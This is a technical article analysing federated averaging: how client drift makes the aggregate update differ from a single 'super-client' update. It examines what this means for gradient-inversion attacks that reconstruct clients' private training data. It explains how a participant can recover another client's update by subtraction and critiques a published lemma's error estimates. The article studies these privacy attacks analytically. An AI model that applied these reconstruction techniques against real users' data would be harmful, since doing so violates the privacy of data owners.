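# Client drift in federated averaging: when an attacker can treat the aggregate update as one client's

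## What does one round of federated averaging reveal, and to whom?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. A central server holds the shared model. The owners, or clients, download it, train it for a while on their own data and send back only the resulting change. The server combines these changes into a new shared model, and the next round begins. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm behind most systems in use. By the end of 2019, Google was using federated learning in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

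Keyboards belong to what Avent and colleagues call the cross-device setting, where the clients are phones or similar devices. There can in principle be up to ten billion clients, and a typical round uses 50 to 5,000. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are institutions such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) gives about the same upper limit and notes that most research had focused on the cross-device setting.

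Raw data never leave the client, which protects privacy better than collecting everything in one place, but the updates still carry information. McMahan and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that if a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient correspond exactly to the words the user typed. Avent and colleagues note that plain federated learning has no formal guarantee of privacy. How much leaks depends on what the observer sees, which differs between the server and another client.

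### One round

Suppose $K$ clients take part in round $t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and the clients together hold $N=\sum_k n_k$. If every client holds the same number $n$, then $N=Kn$. The function $F_k(w)$ is the average loss, or error, of a model with parameters $w$ on client $k$'s examples.

The server first sends the current global model $w^t$ to all $K$ clients. Each client then takes $\tau$ local steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, starting from $w_k^{t,0}=w^t$:

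$$w_k^{t,u+1}=w_k^{t,u}-\eta\,\nabla F_k\!\left(w_k^{t,u}\right),\qquad u=0,\dots,\tau-1 .$$

The client's individual update is the total distance it has moved,

$$\Delta_k=w_k^{t,\tau}-w^t=-\eta\sum_{u=0}^{\tau-1}\nabla F_k\!\left(w_k^{t,u}\right).$$

Finally the server averages, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data, and adds the result to the old model:

$$\Delta=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\Delta_k,\qquad w^{t+1}=w^t+\Delta .$$

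$\Delta$ is the aggregate update. It is equivalent for the clients to send back their models and have those averaged, since they all started from the same $w^t$.

Suppose the model has one parameter, currently 0, and two clients hold equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$. Client B's loss is $\tfrac32(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=-1$ and has three times the curvature. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=2$, A moves to 0.1 and then 0.19, while B moves to −0.3 and then −0.51. The aggregate update is the mean of the two clients' total changes, −0.16.

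A local step is one gradient step, not necessarily a full pass over the data. In practice, clients usually split their data into batches, take a step on each using that batch's gradient, and repeat this for several full passes, called epochs. With $E$ epochs and batches of size $B$, McMahan and colleagues count $\tau=E\,n_k/B$ steps, so a client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 epochs takes 240 steps, and clients with more data take more. These details matter when comparing attacks. Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, attack clients that run 10 epochs of 10 batches with 5 images each, which makes 100 steps on 50 images. Wilson, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, assume instead that each client reuses the same batch for all $\tau$ steps, with $\tau=3$ in their main experiments.

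The special case $\tau=1$, in which each client takes a single step on a single batch, has its own name, FedSGD. If that batch is the client's whole dataset, the round collapses to

$$w^{t+1}=w^t-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\nabla F_k(w^t)=w^t-\eta\,\nabla F(w^t),$$

where $F$ is the average loss over all $N$ examples. This is ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data, and the split into clients has vanished from the formula. It vanishes because every gradient in the sum comes from the same point, $w^t$. From the second local step on, each client computes its gradient at a point of its own, and those points stay on the client. In their analysis of training with $\tau$ local steps, Wang, Tuor and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Federated Learning in Resource Constrained Edge Computing Systems*, define an average model at every step, but note that the participants can observe it only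 when aggregation takes place.

### Recovering data from one gradient

In the simplest leak, an attacker computes the input directly from the gradient, without a search. Each output of a fully connected layer is $z_i=a_i\cdot x+b_i$, where $x$ is the input, $a_i$ is a row of weights and $b_i$ is a bias. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $a_i$ is $(\partial\ell/\partial z_i)\,x$, and the gradient with respect to $b_i$ is $\partial\ell/\partial z_i$. Dividing the first by the second gives exactly $x$, provided that the divisor is not zero. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proves that this works for a network of such layers, whatever its depth. But if the gradient is an average over two examples, the same division gives a weighted mixture of the two inputs.

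For other networks an attacker has to search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, set the problem up as follows. The attacker knows the model $w^t$ and a gradient $g$ that someone computed on a private input and label. It invents a dummy input and label, works out what gradient they would have produced, and adjusts them until the two gradients agree:

$$(\hat x,\hat y)=\arg\min_{x,y}\;\bigl\lVert\nabla\ell(w^t;x,y)-g\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

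Gradient inversion reconstructs a client's training data from its gradient $g$. In FedSGD, the attacker obtains $g$ by dividing the client's update by $-\eta$, so it has to know or guess the learning rate $\eta$. Starting from random noise, Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel and English sentences with only a few wrong tokens.

Their image networks, however, had untrained, random weights and smooth activation functions in place of the usual ones, which made reconstruction easier. Geiping and colleagues reran the method on small colour photographs and measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means closer to the original. It averaged 46 on a small untrained network but only 7, effectively a failure, on a trained ResNet, a standard deep image network. Their own method compares only the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths, and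 adds a preference for smooth images. It scored 18 on the untrained network, much worse than the earlier method, but 14 on the trained ResNet, where the pictures were recognisable.

Everything above concerns one gradient from one client. After $\tau$ steps, $-\Delta_k/\eta$ is a sum of $\tau$ gradients at points the attacker cannot see. The attacker has to simulate the client's training to match this sum, which Dimitrov and colleagues find much harder than attacking FedSGD.

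### Who sees what

The attacker is usually assumed to be an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. In plain FedAvg, this server receives every $\Delta_k$ separately, before any averaging over clients, and knows which client sent it. Geiping and colleagues assume such a server, one that may store and process each user's update separately. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) considers a malicious server, which could also send different models to different users and exploit the differences in what they return.

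Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that hides the individual updates from the server and gives it only the sum of the clients' messages. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. Each message then looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum. Most of the protocol's complexity comes from handling phones that drop out halfway and leave masks uncancelled in the sum. The averaging rule needs only two totals, $\sum_k n_k\Delta_k$ and $\sum_k n_k=N$, so training proceeds as before.

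Secure aggregation does not hide what the sum itself reveals. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model in which some parameter changes only if a user has typed a particular word. Under secure aggregation, the sum still reveals to the server that someone typed the word, but not who.

The third observer is another client. It never receives anyone else's update, but it does receive the global model, so a client that takes part in two consecutive rounds holds both $w^t$ and $w^{t+1}$. Their difference is $\Delta$. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) used such differences to try to infer facts about other participants' data, such as whether a certain person appears in their photos. Wilson and colleagues use the difference to reconstruct the images themselves. Nobody else can notice the subtraction, because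 it happens on the client's own machine, and it is not suspicious in itself. In *FedQS* (2025), a training method with no hostile purpose, every client stores the last two global models and subtracts them to check whether its own update points the same way as the aggregate update.

So a participant and a server behind secure aggregation end up with the same vector. For the participant, though, the difference equals $\Delta$ only if the server simply averages. Some variants multiply the average by a separate server learning rate, which rescales the difference. If the server adds noise to the aggregate or compresses it, the difference only approximates $\Delta$. The participant must also take part in two consecutive rounds. Hospitals in a cross-silo project normally do, but a phone usually doesn't, because in the cross-device setting, as Avent and colleagues describe it, each client will probably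 take part only once in a whole training task.

### Subtracting one's own update

A participant has one advantage over the server behind secure aggregation, which is that it contributed to the average and knows what it put in. Call it client $a$. It knows $\Delta_a$ and $n_a$, and if it also knows $N$ it can compute

$$\frac{N\Delta-n_a\Delta_a}{N-n_a}=\sum_{k\neq a}\frac{n_k}{N-n_a}\,\Delta_k ,$$

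the weighted average of the other $K-1$ updates. With equal datasets the left side is $(K\Delta-\Delta_a)/(K-1)$, and knowing $K$ is enough.

For $K=2$, the sum on the right has a single term with weight 1, so the participant can recover the other client's update exactly, as a server without secure aggregation could. In the toy case, client A computes $2\times(-0.16)-0.19=-0.51$, which is B's update. Averaging therefore doesn't hide the updates of two hospitals that train a model together from each other. Secure aggregation doesn't help, because both hospitals receive the new model.

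With three or more clients, a participant who subtracts its own update is left with an average of the others' updates, which it can't separate by arithmetic alone. Melis and colleagues add that an attacker who infers something from this average may still be unable to trace it to a particular participant. Colluding participants can subtract all their own updates, so $K-1$ of them can isolate the last client's update.

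The attacker in Wilson and colleagues' work leaves its own update in the aggregate instead of subtracting it, and tries to reconstruct all $N$ images. It uses its own images as a check, since their reconstructions come out badly if it has guessed the learning rate or $N$ wrongly. This helps when those numbers are unknown, but it makes the reconstruction problem larger. With two clients that seems hard to justify, because an attacker that knows $N$ could get the other client's update directly by subtraction.

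### Two ways to read the average

An attacker who has an average of several clients' updates would like to treat it as one client's, because gradient inversion was designed for a single client's update. Treating the average this way could mean two quite different things.

One approach is to imagine a super-client, a single client that holds all $N$ examples and trains on them for the same $\tau$ steps. It starts from $v^0=w^t$, repeats $v^{u+1}=v^u-\eta\nabla F(v^u)$, and ends with the update $\Delta^{\mathrm{sc}}=v^\tau-w^t$. The attacker assumes that the aggregate update $\Delta$ is approximately $\Delta^{\mathrm{sc}}$. Wilson and colleagues build their attack on this assumption, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many clients there are or which examples each one holds. The two updates are equal when $\tau=1$ with full batches, by the FedSGD formula. For larger $\tau$ they differ,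 and this difference, the super-client divergence, tends to grow as the clients take more steps.

The other reading is that the aggregate resembles the update of some real client $j$, so that $\Delta\approx\Delta_j$. This depends on how alike the clients are, and it can fail even when the aggregate matches the super-client's update exactly. After one step in the toy case, the aggregate and the super-client's update are both −0.1, but A's update is +0.1 and B's is −0.3. After two steps, the aggregate is still close to the super-client's update, at −0.16 and −0.18 respectively, but A's update is 0.19 and B's is −0.51, so A's has the opposite sign to the aggregate.

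The two readings also let an attacker look for different data. If the aggregate closely matches the super-client's update, the attacker can look for the pooled data, meaning all $N$ examples with no indication of which institution each came from. To infer anything about one institution's data, the attacker needs either a match with that institution's own update or some further way to sort the examples by institution.

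Client drift makes the aggregate update differ from a super-client's. During local steps, the clients' models move away from one another and from the path that pooled training would have taken. In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) explain that each client moves toward the optimum of its own loss, so the average moves toward the mean of those optima, which is generally not the optimum for the pooled data. They show that drift persists even when every client takes part and uses all its data at every step, so it does not depend on random batches. If the toy clients train until they converge, A ends at 1 and B at −1. The aggregate update is then zero, although each client has moved one unit and pooled training would have converged to −0.5. An attacker who treated that zero as a super-client's update would wrongly conclude that the model already fitted the pooled data as well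 as it could.

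## How far does the average of several clients depart from one client holding all the data?

If each client takes one full-batch step, the aggregate update is exactly the update that a single client holding all the data would produce, however different the clients' data are, because gradients add. Distributed training in data centres relies on the same fact to split a batch among many machines. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that FedAvg with one step per client and equal batch sizes reduces to this kind of training.

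Clients drift because of where they compute their gradients, not how many they compute. *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (Patel, Stich and colleagues, 2026) compares FedAvg with mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In mini-batch SGD, each client also computes many gradients per round, but it computes them all at the shared model, and the server then takes one step along their average. No client moves away from the shared model, so there is no client drift.

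The match at $\tau=1$ depends on plain gradient descent. Adam, an alternative, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so its first step moves each parameter by about $\eta$ regardless of the gradient's size. In the toy case, clients A and B start from $w=0$ with gradients −1 and 3. With Adam and $\eta=0.1$, A would move to 0.1 and B to −0.1, giving an aggregate update of zero, while a super-client would move to −0.1. Batch normalisation also breaks the match, because it rescales each example using the statistics of its batch, and pooling the data changes those statistics. The calculations below use neither Adam nor batch normalisation.

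### What the second step adds

Now suppose every client takes $\tau$ full-batch steps. At the starting point $w^t$, client $k$ has gradient $g_k=\nabla F_k(w^t)$ and Hessian $H_k=\nabla^2F_k(w^t)$. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which determines how the gradient changes as the model moves. With a single parameter, it is the curvature of the loss. The pooled loss has gradient $g=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}g_k$ and Hessian $H=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}H_k$.

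After $u$ small steps, client $k$ has moved by about $-\eta u\,g_k$. Its gradient there is about $g_k-\eta u\,H_kg_k$. Adding up the $\tau$ gradients it uses, for $u=0$ to $\tau-1$, and multiplying by $-\eta$ gives its individual update:

$$\Delta_k=-\eta\tau\,g_k+\eta^2\,\frac{\tau(\tau-1)}{2}\,H_kg_k+O(\eta^3).$$

The super-client follows the same rule with $H$ and $g$ in place of $H_k$ and $g_k$. When the server averages the $\Delta_k$, the terms in $\eta$ add up to $-\eta\tau g$, which is also the super-client's leading term, and they cancel in the difference. What remains is

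$$\Delta-\Delta^{\mathrm{sc}}=\eta^2\,\frac{\tau(\tau-1)}{2}\Bigl(\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}H_kg_k-Hg\Bigr)+O(\eta^3).$$

The bracket is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is a covariance:

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}H_kg_k-Hg=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,(H_k-H)(g_k-g).$$

To second order, the super-client divergence is $\eta^2\tau(\tau-1)/2$ times the weighted covariance between the clients' curvatures and their gradients. The factor $\tau(\tau-1)/2$ is the number of pairs of steps, since each step's gradient includes a small correction for every earlier step.

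The sum is zero if all clients have the same gradient at $w^t$ or the same Hessian. Even if they differ in both, the products cancel when the more sharply curved clients have gradients above the average about as often as below it.

The same expansion was derived independently in work on model merging, where people train copies of one model on separate tasks and add up the changes. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with suitably scaled learning rates, the merged model exactly equals a jointly trained one after one full-batch step, and afterwards differs from it by a term in $\eta^2$ built from Hessians and gradients. The paper's upper bound on that term for feed-forward networks contains the same count of pairs, $\tau(\tau-1)/2$. *Model Merging* (2026) restates the theorem and describes separate and joint training as diverging whenever the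 loss curves differently across tasks. By the covariance identity, a gap of order $\eta^2$ also requires the tasks' gradients to differ.

Zhou and colleagues also give some evidence that the leading term dominates in practice. Across seven image benchmarks, the first epoch of fine-tuning accounted for the largest share of the total gradient length, and the gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. This lends some support to treating a long run as one big gradient step. But the models were pretrained, and an epoch in the theorem is a single full-batch step, whereas an ordinary epoch of fine-tuning contains many steps on small batches.

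### Two clients and one parameter

The toy case shows how accurate the second-order formula is, because its exact answer is easy to compute. As before, client A has curvature 1 and its optimum at 1, client B has curvature 3 and its optimum at −1, and both start from $w=0$ with $\eta=0.1$. The pooled loss has curvature 2, its optimum at −0.5, and gradient 1 at the start.

A's curvature is 1 below the average and its gradient, −1, is 2 below. B's curvature is 1 above the average and its gradient, 3, is 2 above. The product of the two deviations is 2 for both A and B, so the covariance is 2 and the predicted gap is $0.01\,\tau(\tau-1)$.

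On a quadratic loss, each step multiplies a model's distance from its optimum by a fixed factor, which is 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.8 for the super-client. After $\tau$ steps, A is at $1-0.9^\tau$, B at $-(1-0.7^\tau)$ and the super-client at $-0.5\,(1-0.8^\tau)$.

| Local steps $\tau$ | Aggregate update | Super-client update | Actual gap | Second-order formula | Gap as share of super-client update |
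|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −0.160 | −0.180 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 11% |
| 3 | −0.193 | −0.244 | 0.051 | 0.06 | 21% |
| 5 | −0.211 | −0.336 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 37% |
| 10 | −0.160 | −0.446 | 0.286 | 0.90 | 64% |
| 20 | −0.060 | −0.494 | 0.434 | 3.80 | 88% |
| No limit | 0 | −0.500 | 0.500 | – | 100% |

At $\tau=2$ the formula is exact, because two steps on a quadratic loss produce no terms beyond $\eta^2$. At $\tau=5$ it overstates the gap by 60%, and by $\tau=20$ it is useless. The formula extrapolates from the gradients and curvatures at the start, but the actual gradients shrink as each client nears its own optimum. The next term in the expansion, of order $\eta^3$, subtracts 0.09 at $\tau=5$, which removes most of the error.

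The aggregate update is largest at five steps and then shrinks towards zero, because by then B has nearly reached −1 while A is still moving the other way. To three decimals, the aggregate is −0.160 after both two steps and ten. An attacker who didn't know $\tau$ could not use the update to tell these two rounds apart, although the super-client's updates would differ by a factor of 2.5.

If both clients instead have curvature 2, with optima still at 1 and −1, five steps from $w=0$ move A by 0.672 and B by −0.672. The aggregate is zero, and so is the super-client's update, since the pooled optimum is at 0. From $w=0.5$, five steps move A by 0.336 and B by −1.008. Their average is −0.336, which again equals the super-client's update. The two match from any starting point because, with equal curvature, each step shrinks the distance to every optimum by the same factor, so averaging the clients'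 updates gives the same result as training on the pooled data. The gap is therefore zero at every $\tau$, however far apart the clients move.

*A New Theoretical Perspective on Data Heterogeneity in Federated Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general form of this. The paper defines a constant that bounds how far the average of the clients' gradients, each taken at that client's own model, can differ from the pooled gradient at the average model. The constant is zero for quadratic losses with a common Hessian, even when the clients' gradients differ by arbitrarily large amounts. The paper's comparison model differs slightly from a super-client because it takes each step from the clients' current average, whereas a super-client follows its own path from $w^t$. This difference disappears when the gap is zero and matters more as the gap grows.

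The reverse case, with equal gradients but unequal curvatures, leaves a small gap. Suppose both clients start with gradient 1 but keep curvatures 1 and 3. After three steps the aggregate is −0.245 and the super-client's update is −0.244. The second-order term of the gap is zero, and the remaining 0.001 is a third-order effect that arises because the clients take the same first step and then diverge due to their different curvatures. Outside the quadratic case, clients with identical Hessians can also have a gap of order $\eta^3$, because the Hessian varies with the parameters and the clients reach different parameters.

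A super-client starting at the pooled optimum would stay there, so the whole aggregate update from that point is error. In the toy case, two steps from the optimum at −0.5 take A 0.285 to the right and B 0.255 to the left, so the aggregate moves by 0.015. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2022) calls this quantity, divided by $\eta\tau$, the "average drift at optimum". For quadratic losses, the paper expresses it exactly as a polynomial in each client's Hessian applied to that client's gradient. It also argues that the usual worst-case analyses are pessimistic because they bound the average length of the clients' individual deviations, while the global model's movement depends on the length of their average. In the equal-curvature example, the individual deviations are large but their average is zero.

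### Clients whose data come from the same source

So far the clients' losses have differed by design. Clients that draw independent examples from one distribution, so that their data are IID, still end up with somewhat different gradients and Hessians, by luck of the draw. In the June 2025 revision of their paper, Wilson and colleagues prove a lemma about the gap that results:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta-\Delta^{\mathrm{sc}}\bigr]\approx\frac{\tau(\tau-1)}{2}\;\eta^2\;\frac{K-1}{N}\;\mathrm{Cov}(J,g).$$

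The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(J,g)$ is taken over randomly drawn examples, where $J$ and $g$ are the Hessian and gradient of a single example's loss. It equals the mean of the product $Jg$ minus the product of the means, and is a vector with one entry per model parameter.

Their proof works through $\tau=2$ and $\tau=3$ and then proceeds by induction, but the result also follows from the covariance identity by counting. A client with $n$ examples has $H_k=\frac1n\sum_iJ_i$ and $g_k=\frac1n\sum_jg_j$, so the product $H_kg_k$ averages over $n^2$ pairs of examples. When $i$ and $j$ are different examples they are independent, and the pair contributes $\mathbb{E}[J]\,\mathbb{E}[g]$ on average. In $n$ of the pairs, an example meets itself and contributes an additional $\mathrm{Cov}(J,g)$. Hence

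$$\mathbb{E}[H_kg_k]=\mathbb{E}[J]\,\mathbb{E}[g]+\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Cov}(J,g),\qquad \mathbb{E}[Hg]=\mathbb{E}[J]\,\mathbb{E}[g]+\frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Cov}(J,g).$$

Subtracting leaves the covariance times $\frac1n-\frac1N=\frac{K-1}{N}$, and multiplying by $\eta^2\tau(\tau-1)/2$ gives the lemma. At its second step, a client reuses examples that have already moved the model. The gap arises because each example accounts for a larger share of that earlier movement when the dataset is small.

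The lemma assumes that the examples are IID across clients and that every client has the same number of them, takes the same number of steps with the same learning rate, and reuses its whole batch at every step. Wilson and colleagues replace each gradient with a linear approximation around the starting weights and drop terms beyond $\eta^2$. They also assume that the attacker has already found the right images and labels, so the lemma isolates the error from simulating one client instead of $K$.

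The factor is still $(K-1)/N$ when the clients differ in size, because the self-pairs contribute $\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n_k}=\frac KN$ whatever the individual $n_k$. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that splitting the images unevenly made a negligible difference to their reconstructions.

Reusing the same batch matters much more. If a client splits its $n$ examples into $m$ batches and takes one step on each, it uses no example twice in a single epoch, and for IID data the expected second-order gap is zero. Here the super-client trains at each step on the union of the clients' current batches. Over $E$ epochs the client uses each batch $E$ times, and the same counting gives a gap of $m(E-1)/(Em-1)$ times what the lemma predicts for the same total number of steps. For the clients in Dimitrov and colleagues' experiments, with 10 epochs of 10 batches, that is 91%. With two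 epochs it would be 53%. So the lemma approximates the expected gap fairly well for clients that make many passes over their data, but greatly overstates it for those that make only one.

The size of $\mathrm{Cov}(J,g)$ depends on the model. For example, suppose a linear regression has $d$ independent, standard normal features, and its labels come from a true model $w^*$ plus independent noise. Then the average gradient at $w$ is $w-w^*$, and the covariance is $(d+1)(w-w^*)$. With $d=100$, four clients with 16 examples each, $\eta=0.01$ and three local steps, the expected gap is about 4.7% of the leading term of the update. With one feature instead of 100, it would be 0.1%.

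In this model, the expected gap points in the opposite direction to the update, so the average of several clients falls short of where one client holding all the data would end up, as in the toy case. To an attacker, the shortfall would look much like a slightly smaller learning rate.

Wang, Das and colleagues use a regression model of this kind to argue that differences between clients do not harm FedAvg, because as the number of clients grows, it converges to $w^*$ at least as fast as ordinary gradient descent. But in the same limit, the aggregate update in any one round still differs from the super-client's unless training has already reached $w^*$. Good convergence therefore does not show that an attacker can use the super-client approximation during training.

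### Is the cubic term really negligible?

The lemma keeps only the term in $\eta^2$. To justify this, Wilson and colleagues work out the case $\tau=3$, where the expected gap is three times the gap at $\tau=2$ plus a term in $\eta^3$. They argue that with a learning rate such as 0.003, the extra factor of $\eta$ makes the cubic term small unless its covariances are several orders of magnitude larger than $\mathrm{Cov}(J,g)$. As a stress test, they set $N=64$, $K=4$, $\mathrm{Cov}(J,g)$ to 1, the other covariances to 100 and the mean curvature to 1,000, and report that the quadratic term is still 33.1 times as large as the cubic one.

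That figure does not follow from those values. The formula gives 33.1 if the mean curvature is 1 rather than 1,000 and the factor of three on the quadratic term is left out. With a mean curvature of 1,000, the cubic term is almost twice as large as the quadratic term and has the opposite sign.

The slip is less damaging than it looks, because gradient descent is unstable in any direction where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is about 667 here. Nobody could train for long with the values in the stress test. It does change what the argument requires, though. The part of the cubic term that matters most is roughly the quadratic term multiplied by

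$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\,(\tau-2)\,\eta\times(\text{mean curvature}).$$

A small $\eta$ is therefore not sufficient by itself. The product of learning rate, curvature and number of steps has to be small.

Real networks may not meet this condition. Wang, Wang and colleagues estimated how fast the pooled gradient can change as the model moves, which is roughly the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Their estimates were about 122 for a small network on handwritten digits and 323 for a convolutional network on small colour photographs. At $\eta=0.003$ and $\tau=3$, the cubic correction in that direction would be about a quarter of the quadratic term for the first network and two thirds for the second. These figures are only a rough check, because Wilson and colleagues attacked different networks, with untrained weights, and most directions are probably much flatter. Even so, "negligible"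 seems too strong, and one of Wilson and colleagues' experiments used a learning rate of 0.03, ten times higher.

For longer local training, they assume that the higher-order terms stay no larger than at $\tau=3$. But the cubic coefficient grows as $\tau(\tau-1)(\tau-2)/6$, rising from 1 at three steps to 120 at ten, while the quadratic coefficient rises only from 3 to 45. Their linear approximation of the gradient also leaves out third derivatives of the loss, which enter at the same order, $\eta^3$. The lemma is best read as a statement about the first few steps, since in the toy case the formula is already 60% too high at five steps.

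### More steps, or longer steps

Wilson and colleagues sum up the lemma by saying that the divergence increases quadratically with the number of local iterations. That is right for the absolute gap while the expansion holds. But the update grows too. Its leading term is $-\eta\tau g$, so relative to the update the gap is about

$$\frac{\eta(\tau-1)}{2}\times\frac{\text{length of the covariance}}{\text{length of }g},$$

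which grows linearly. For an attacker trying to match a simulated update to an observed one, this relative error is usually the more informative number. In the toy case it is 11% at two steps, 21% at three and 37% at five, close to the straight line of 10%, 20% and 40% that the formula predicts. The absolute gap grew sixfold between two steps and five.

The number of steps also means little without the learning rate. Written in terms of the product $\eta\tau$, the second-order gap is

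$$\frac{(\eta\tau)^2}{2}\Bigl(1-\frac1\tau\Bigr)\times\text{covariance}.$$

For a fixed $\eta\tau$, taking more and smaller steps can at most double the gap that two steps would give. In the toy case, two steps at $\eta=0.1$ leave a gap of 0.020, and twenty steps at $\eta=0.01$, which cover about the same distance, leave 0.029. Twenty steps at $\eta=0.1$ leave 0.434. Knowing that clients ran 20 local steps is therefore not enough to judge whether the super-client approximation holds, because it may hold well at a low enough learning rate and may fail after three steps at a high one.

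The convergence theory has the same structure. In the bound that Wang, Wang and colleagues prove for FedAvg, the error due to differences between clients grows with the square of $\eta(\tau-1)$. The bound is on a squared length, so the length itself grows in proportion to $\eta(\tau-1)$. There is also evidence at much larger scale from DiLoCo, a variant of FedAvg for pretraining language models on clusters of chips that communicate rarely. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes how DiLoCo's performance worsens as the number of local steps rises, and attributes this to averaged updates that are less aligned with what tightly synchronised training would have produced.

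### More clients, or more data

The remaining factor in the lemma is $(K-1)/N$. Wilson and colleagues conclude from it that the super-client approximation improves with fewer clients and with more examples overall. Each conclusion is correct if the other quantity stays fixed, but a new client usually brings its own data, so $K$ and $N$ rise together.

| Clients $K$ | Factor with $N=64$ examples in total | Factor with $n=16$ examples per client |
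|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 0.234 | 0.059 |

When a fixed set of 64 examples is divided among more clients, the expected gap grows linearly with the number of clients, because each client's dataset becomes smaller and less typical of the pool. The gap is 15 times as large with 16 clients as with two. If every client instead holds 16 examples, the factor $(1-1/K)/n$ levels off just above 0.06 as clients are added. Going from four clients to 16 then widens the expected gap by only a quarter, and adding even more clients has little further effect.

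So after the first few clients, the lemma explains little of why reconstructions get worse as more equal-sized clients join a round. An attacker also has to separate more images from a single update, which would be difficult even if the aggregate matched the super-client perfectly.

Doubling the number of examples per client, $n$, with $K$ fixed halves the expected gap, because each client's average gradient and Hessian get closer to those of the pool. For non-IID clients, more data cannot remove the gap entirely, because part of the difference between clients comes from their distributions and would remain however many examples they collected.

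### The average over many rounds and the gap in one

The lemma gives the expected value of a vector. The gap points in different directions across repeated draws of the data, and these deviations cancel in the expectation. But an attacker faces a single round with a single draw, so the typical length of the gap matters more than its mean.

The two can be very different. Take a model with one parameter and enough examples per client for the clients' averages to be roughly normal. Let $r$ be the correlation between curvature and gradient across examples. The standard deviation of the second-order gap, divided by its mean, is then

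$$\frac{\sqrt{1+r^2}}{r\sqrt{K-1}} .$$

With two clients, the spread of the gap is at least 1.4 times its mean, even under perfect correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, the spread is about five times the mean for two clients and 1.3 times the mean for 16. If the correlation is zero, the expected gap under the lemma is zero, yet almost every round has a gap. This happens in the linear regression model at $w^*$, where the clients' updates still point in different directions by chance.

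The spread also depends differently on the number of clients: it is proportional to $\sqrt{K-1}/N$, while the mean is proportional to $(K-1)/N$. With 16 examples per client, going from two clients to 16 nearly doubles the mean gap and halves the spread around it. Which effect is larger depends on $r$, and nobody seems to have measured $r$ in networks with millions of parameters. If the total amount of data is fixed, both the mean gap and the spread grow with the number of clients. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) reports a related result for linear regression with a simplified form of DiLoCo: at the same total batch size and learning rates, several workers that train locally and then average generate more noise than a single worker.

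Wilson and colleagues average over the random initial weights as well as the data, which allows further cancellation. In the regression model the covariance is $(d+1)(w-w^*)$, so if the starting weights are equally likely to fall on either side of $w^*$, its average over initialisations is zero, although nearly every individual start produces a systematic gap. The attacker knows the starting weights, since the server sent them. The covariance at those weights and the random draw of data in that round determine how wrong the super-client approximation will be.

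## What changes when clients hold different kinds of data?

Two hospitals with different patients, or two phone owners who write in different languages, draw their examples from different distributions. Because their data are non-IID, their gradients and curvatures differ even without sampling noise. The super-client divergence therefore usually stays above some positive minimum, however much data each client collects.

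### The part of the gap that more data leaves in place

Suppose client $k$ draws its $n$ examples from a distribution of its own, with average gradient $\bar g_k$ and average Hessian $\bar H_k$. Examples within a client are still independent, so the counting argument behind the IID lemma works client by client. It gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta-\Delta^{\mathrm{sc}}\bigr]\approx\eta^2\,\frac{\tau(\tau-1)}{2}\Bigl(C_{\text{between}}+\frac{K-1}{N}\,C_{\text{within}}\Bigr),\qquad C_{\text{between}}=\frac1K\sum_k(\bar H_k-\bar H)(\bar g_k-\bar g),$$

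where $\bar H$ and $\bar g$ are averages over the clients. $C_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance between the Hessian and gradient of single examples inside a client, averaged over clients. If all clients share one distribution, $C_{\text{between}}$ is zero and the IID lemma returns. Otherwise $C_{\text{between}}$ sets the floor, and $n$ does not appear in it.

In the toy case with clients A and B, $C_{\text{between}}$ is 2. Suppose examples also vary within each client, so $C_{\text{within}}$ is 2 as well. The bracket is then 2.06 with 16 examples per client and 2.0006 with 1,600. A hundred times as much data therefore narrows the expected gap by 3%, compared with 99% if the clients were IID.

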